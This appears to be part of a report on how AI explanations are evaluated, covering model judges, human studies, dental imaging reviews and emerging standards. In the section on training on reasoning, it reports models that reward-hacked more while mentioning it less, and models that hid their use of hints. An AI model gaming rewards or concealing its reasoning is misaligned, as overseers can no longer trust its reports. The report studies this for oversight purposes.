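Experts can't read thousands of written explanations, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge to apply the experts' rubric. The judge receives the case, the explanation and one criterion at a time, and labels the explanation as meeting the criterion or not. To check these labels, experts score a sample of the same explanations. The evaluators then calculate agreement between the judge and the experts, for example with kappa, and compare it with agreement among the experts. The sample should exclude any explanations used to adjust the judge's instructions, because agreement on those will overestimate agreement on others.

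OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades responses to 5,000 health conversations using 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, each with points to add or subtract. A model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is the total divided by the maximum possible. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on these decisions about as much as physicians agreed with each other. However, HealthBench grades answers rather than explanations, so a response can earn full marks for sound advice regardless of what led the model to give it.

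The same scoring could work for explanations of an admission flag. In a hypothetical rubric, mentioning the low oxygen reading adds 5 points, giving its normal range adds 3, and citing a fever that isn't in the record subtracts 4. An explanation that mentions the reading, omits the normal range and cites the fever would score 1 out of 8. A model can judge all three items from the explanation and the patient's record.

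Model judges tend to favour answers in certain positions in a comparison, longer answers, and possibly answers they wrote themselves (Zheng and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). An evaluator can test for these biases by swapping the order of the answers, padding an explanation with empty sentences, and adding a judge from another developer. Gema and colleagues used two judges from different developers. Their agreement was substantial (0.75, where 1 is perfect), but one judge found more disclosure than the other for every model tested.

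Automated judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Young compared two automated methods without any human labels, so the comparison can't show whether either one matches human judgment. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the model judge's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them. When experts disagree among themselves, as the seven who rated control-system explanations in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* did, an automated judge has no stable standard to match.

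Even a judge that agreed perfectly with experts would share their main limitation of having only the text to assess. Brodeur and colleagues, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (first released in 2024), had physicians score the diagnostic reasoning that OpenAI's o1-preview wrote for 80 cases. The model got full marks on 78. That is strong evidence that the reasoning was medically sound and well presented, but the scale doesn't test whether the stated reasons produced the diagnosis. A rubric also needs an item for overstatement, a common fault in Xu and colleagues' dermatology explanations, or it may reward fluent writing that hides it.

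### Training on how the reasoning reads

The danger grows when developers use such scores to train the model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a training run in which the grader had access to the model's written reasoning, looking for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task properly).

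Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone who read only that would have thought the model was improving. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from 89 to 80. The training reduced how much the model wrote about hacking, but hacking itself seems to have increased. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the decline. This was one small run and not part of any released model, but it fits earlier work by Baker and colleagues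 at OpenAI, who warned in 2025 that penalising suspicious reasoning can teach models to hide it.

Models can also learn to hide what influenced their answers when the grading ignores their reasoning. According to Young's summary of Anthropic's study, when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Leaving the reasoning out of the grading therefore removes one cause of low fidelity but doesn't guarantee that models will disclose what influenced their answers.

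The same problem could affect any score for how an explanation reads, including an expert rubric. Training a model to write reasons that clinicians find relevant and convincing rewards those reasons whether or not they are true. The easiest way for the model to earn that reward may be to change its explanations without changing how it makes decisions. If a supplier reports higher rubric scores after such training, the hospital should ask for results from a hint or prediction test that was not used in the training.

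## Why there is no agreed method

A hospital can ask a supplier for evidence that its AI system's explanations are good, but no standard specifies which tests to run. Researchers disagree about what to measure, and many measure very little.

### Counting properties and human studies

Timo Speith reviewed the literature that classifies evaluation methods and found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. Many of the terms were synonyms or overlapped, so there must be fewer distinct properties. Speith presented the count as a preliminary result at a 2025 seminar, which Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on in *Explainability in Focus*.

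Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how often researchers test explanations on people. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, in three steps:

1. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning", which gave 18,254 papers.
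2. They kept the papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Only 253 did.
3. Three people scored each of these papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found a study with human participants in 128 of the other 237.

The headline figure is 128 out of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. It is probably much too low, because nobody read 18,001 of them. The second search looked for a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "test" or "evaluation". It would have missed an abstract that mentioned "a user study" or 30 radiologists rating the heatmaps, and any paper that described its experiment only in the main text.

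Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. The error may be larger, because the review of about 300 papers mentioned earlier found user studies in one in seven papers (one in five, according to Suh and colleagues). *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* found 82 user studies in healthcare alone, even though it excluded preprints and studies in which a person played the part of the AI.

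The team's finding about the 237 papers it did read is more reliable. All of these papers used a phrase that suggested human testing, but 109 reported no such test. Some of the 109 argued that their method was explainable by design, and others had only compared its output with human annotations. Of the 128 papers with a human study, 13 didn't say how many people took part. Many of the studies asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

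### How dental researchers check their heatmaps

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 studies published since 2022. The AI models in these studies performed tasks such as finding tooth decay on X-rays, and 36 of the studies used GradCAM to explain the models.

| What the researchers did | Studies out of 61 |
| --- | --- |
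| Checked whether the explanation pointed to a sensible place, mostly by eye | 56 |
| Had clinicians or other experts review the explanations | 28 |
| Ran a structured study with human readers | 16 |
| Relied mainly on a formal measure of overlap with a marked area | 6 |
| Measured usability | 3 |
| Measured clinicians' trust | 1 |
| Tested fidelity | 0 |

Dental researchers therefore test mostly for plausibility. The reviewers counted no studies that tested fidelity, partly because their definition excluded eight studies with other quantitative analyses. A looser definition might have included a few of these, but fidelity testing would still be rare.

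The reviewers used two established checklists to judge the risk of bias in the studies, and rated it high in 48 of them. They found no such checklist for evaluating explanations, so they could record what each team did but had no standard way to rate how well the team did it.

### Causes of the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is only about words, and a glossary would fix it. The same property is "stability" in the work of Stumpf and colleagues, "continuity" in the healthcare review and "consistency" in the framework by Lago and colleagues.

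Other disagreements are real but hidden because people use the same word, such as "explanation", to mean different things. A March 2025 draft of an international specification (ISO/IEC, 2025) allows an explanation to express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the AI's decision, while a justification gives reasons sufficient for the decision, whether or not they affected it. For example, an oxygen saturation of 89% may justify admitting a patient even if the model flagged her for admission because she came by ambulance.

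Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defended justifications at the seminar. He would judge them by whether the facts are correct, the reasoning is sound, the user can follow it and it helps the user predict other answers. This approach suits a doctor who wants to check a conclusion, but not an auditor looking for discrimination. A fidelity test would penalise a justification for lacking a quality its designers never intended, so evaluators should establish which kind of explanation they have before choosing a test.

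Expert time is another constraint. The healthcare studies had an average of 34.5 participants, and about half of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, note that researchers can add another computed measure afterwards with little effort, but can't easily repeat a user study with a better design.

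Nava Tintarev told the seminar that few researchers repeat each other's studies. Sokol and Vogt say that researchers tend either to reuse questionable study designs or to invent new ones. This makes conflicting results hard to interpret. In the healthcare review, one study found that senior physicians performed better than junior ones, and another found no significant difference. One study found that people considered explanations less useful on difficult cases, while two found the opposite. The studies used different tasks, models and participants, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

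A standard could remove some of these causes but not others:

| Cause | What a standard could do | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistent terms | Define each property once | Researchers would have to adopt the definitions |
| Different users and purposes | List suitable tests for each use | No single ranking of explanations would suit everyone |
| No reference answer | Require tests on models with known rules or planted flaws | Success there may not carry over to complicated models |
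| Cost of expert time | Provide shared cases, questions and software | Experts would still have to take part |
| Few replications | Require enough detail for others to repeat a study | Journals and funders would have to reward repetition |

### Attempts at agreement

The seminar took place at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and brought together 20 researchers who study AI or how people use computers. They agreed on working definitions that separate perceived from actual understanding, and trust from reliance. They also recommended checking fidelity and stability before running user studies, and choosing the remaining measures by use:

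| Use | Main measures |
| --- | --- |
| Improving a model | Whether experts improve it more with explanations than without them |
| Auditing a model | The auditor's actual understanding, fidelity, stability, how many cases the explanations cover, and the auditor's stated trust |
| Supporting a decision | Correct decisions and appropriate reliance, with understanding as an optional extra |

Most of these choices are sensible, but stated trust is an odd measure for an audit. An auditor who finds a serious fault should trust the system less, so a fall in trust may mean that the explanation worked.

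The participants also planned experiments. In one, nurses decide which of ten patients should get the only free intensive care bed. They choose alone, see the AI's ranking and then choose again. One group sees only the ranking, another also sees counterfactuals, and a third also sees feature attributions. The AI is right in 80% of the cases, and the researchers report results separately for right and wrong advice. This design covers all four arms described earlier, because the nurses' first choices show how well they do alone and the AI's accuracy is known.

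A plan for testing a hiring system is weaker because it relies heavily on a questionnaire about whether the system seems fair, and online participants might play the job applicants. People can easily think an unfair system is fair, especially if its explanations are persuasive. The plan also includes tests of fidelity and stability, which could reveal the problem.

These were designs for experiments that had not been completed. The seminar's report sets no pass marks and leaves the choice of fidelity formula open, so two teams could follow it and still rank the same explanations differently.

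The healthcare review takes its definitions from past research, starting with 30 properties from an earlier framework. It classifies each study by what the study measured, regardless of the term used, which is a good way to deal with inconsistent terms. It then uses the results to recommend properties to measure for different systems and users.

However, a framework based on existing studies has the same gaps as those studies. According to the review's table of properties, 29 studies examined trust and 25 examined whether the explanation contained what users expected. Only two examined reliance, and only one examined whether the explanation was correct about the model. This last number is low partly because the review covered only studies with users, which leaves out purely computed tests of fidelity. Fifty studies concerned decision support and one concerned auditing, so they offer little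 guidance for auditors.

The most formal attempt is *TS 6254*, a technical specification released in September 2025 by ISO/IEC (2025), the joint publisher of many international technology standards. It acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as its umbrella term, defined as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Under this definition, explainability depends on the audience, so a system could be explainable to its developers but not to nurses.

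*TS 6254* has a section of about two pages, out of more than 60, on evaluating explanations. Its stated scope is to describe methods and advise on when to use them. It helps developers choose and describe a method, but its scope does not include setting a minimum quality for explanations.

### Standards in progress and legal requirements

In November 2025, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) authorised work on a *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would set mandatory requirements for calling a system partially or fully explainable. IEEE still lists the standard as under development. An IEEE guide approved in February 2024 covers the performance evaluation of explainable AI, along with its definitions, methods and applications.

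The EU's AI Act has requirements that bear on explanations but doesn't specify how to test their quality. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. It mentions interpretation tools but gives no fidelity measure, comprehension test or pass mark.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that human oversight requirements are hard to check with traditional compliance testing. For example, an inspector can confirm that a screen displays a warning about automation bias, but needs an experiment to learn whether nurses still follow wrong advice. The paper also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules on human involvement in AI-driven decisions.

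European standards are supposed to fill in the details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these "harmonised" standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications that companies can use to help demonstrate compliance. The work has been slow, and in October 2025 CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

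The draft most relevant to users' decisions covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published an English version in August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes sections on testing for automation bias and on helping overseers interpret outputs. The testing section is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a detailed procedure. A test of automation bias would also measure how much people rely on the system, not whether its explanations are true. A separate draft covers transparency.

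The gates that Lago and colleagues propose are not US FDA policy. A supplier that cites any of these documents may have met a useful requirement, but the hospital still needs to ask how the supplier tested its explanations.

### What to standardise

One option is for every study to report the same few measures. Readers could then compare methods and combine small studies, and researchers would find it harder to report only the measures on which their method did well. According to the healthcare review, Löfström and colleagues identified four widely accepted candidates: performance, appropriate trust, satisfaction and fidelity.

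Suh and colleagues answer the objection that tests with people are biased and hard to run. They point out that the standard datasets for measuring AI accuracy are also biased and took a long time to build, yet researchers use them. This is a good argument for imperfect tests with people but a weaker one for a single fidelity score, because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against. If a standard required one flawed score, developers would optimise for it, and the resulting agreement would be misleading.

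Suh and colleagues also compare explanations to drugs, which companies must test on people before selling them. But drug trials measure different outcomes for different drugs, such as pain for a painkiller, while a cancer drug trial may measure survival. The comparison therefore supports requiring developers to test explanations on people, but with measures that suit each use.

Sokol and Vogt doubt that a single formula could work for every explanation, and propose testing the parts of a system separately before testing the whole. Software could check whether an algorithm's output is correct, and users could judge how the system presents it. Developers could then build new systems from a library of tested parts.

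This would save expert time, but the parts may affect one another, as the algorithm and its presentation may have done in the experiment by Kares and colleagues. Sokol and Vogt also suggest that new counterfactual algorithms would need only computed checks, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. That seems optimistic, because computed scores were poor predictors of people's ratings of counterfactuals in the study by Liedeker and colleagues. Testing the parts can rule out bad ones, but the finished system still needs a test with its intended users.

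Setting standards for each use is also difficult in practice, because somebody has to decide how finely to divide the uses. Triage nurses and radiologists both make medical decisions, but they differ in how much time they have and what they need to know. One standard for all of medicine might therefore omit what matters most in a particular job, but separate standards for every job would leave too few studies to compare under each one.

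A third option is to standardise reporting and let researchers choose their measures. Al-Hammad and colleagues mention three such guidelines in medicine, TRIPOD+AI, CLAIM and DECIDE-AI, which cover AI prediction models, medical imaging studies and early clinical evaluations. None is specifically about explanations. A guideline for explanations could require researchers to report the number and expertise of participants, the exact questions, the comparison group, and the formula and settings behind every computed score. The scorecards described earlier would provide a format.

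Reporting rules are the easiest to introduce because people who disagree about fidelity can still agree to say how they measured it. Such rules would have exposed the 13 human studies that didn't state their number of participants. But they can't make a weak test informative. A team could also still try ten measures and report only the best three, unless the rules required researchers to name their measures before seeing the results and then report all of them.
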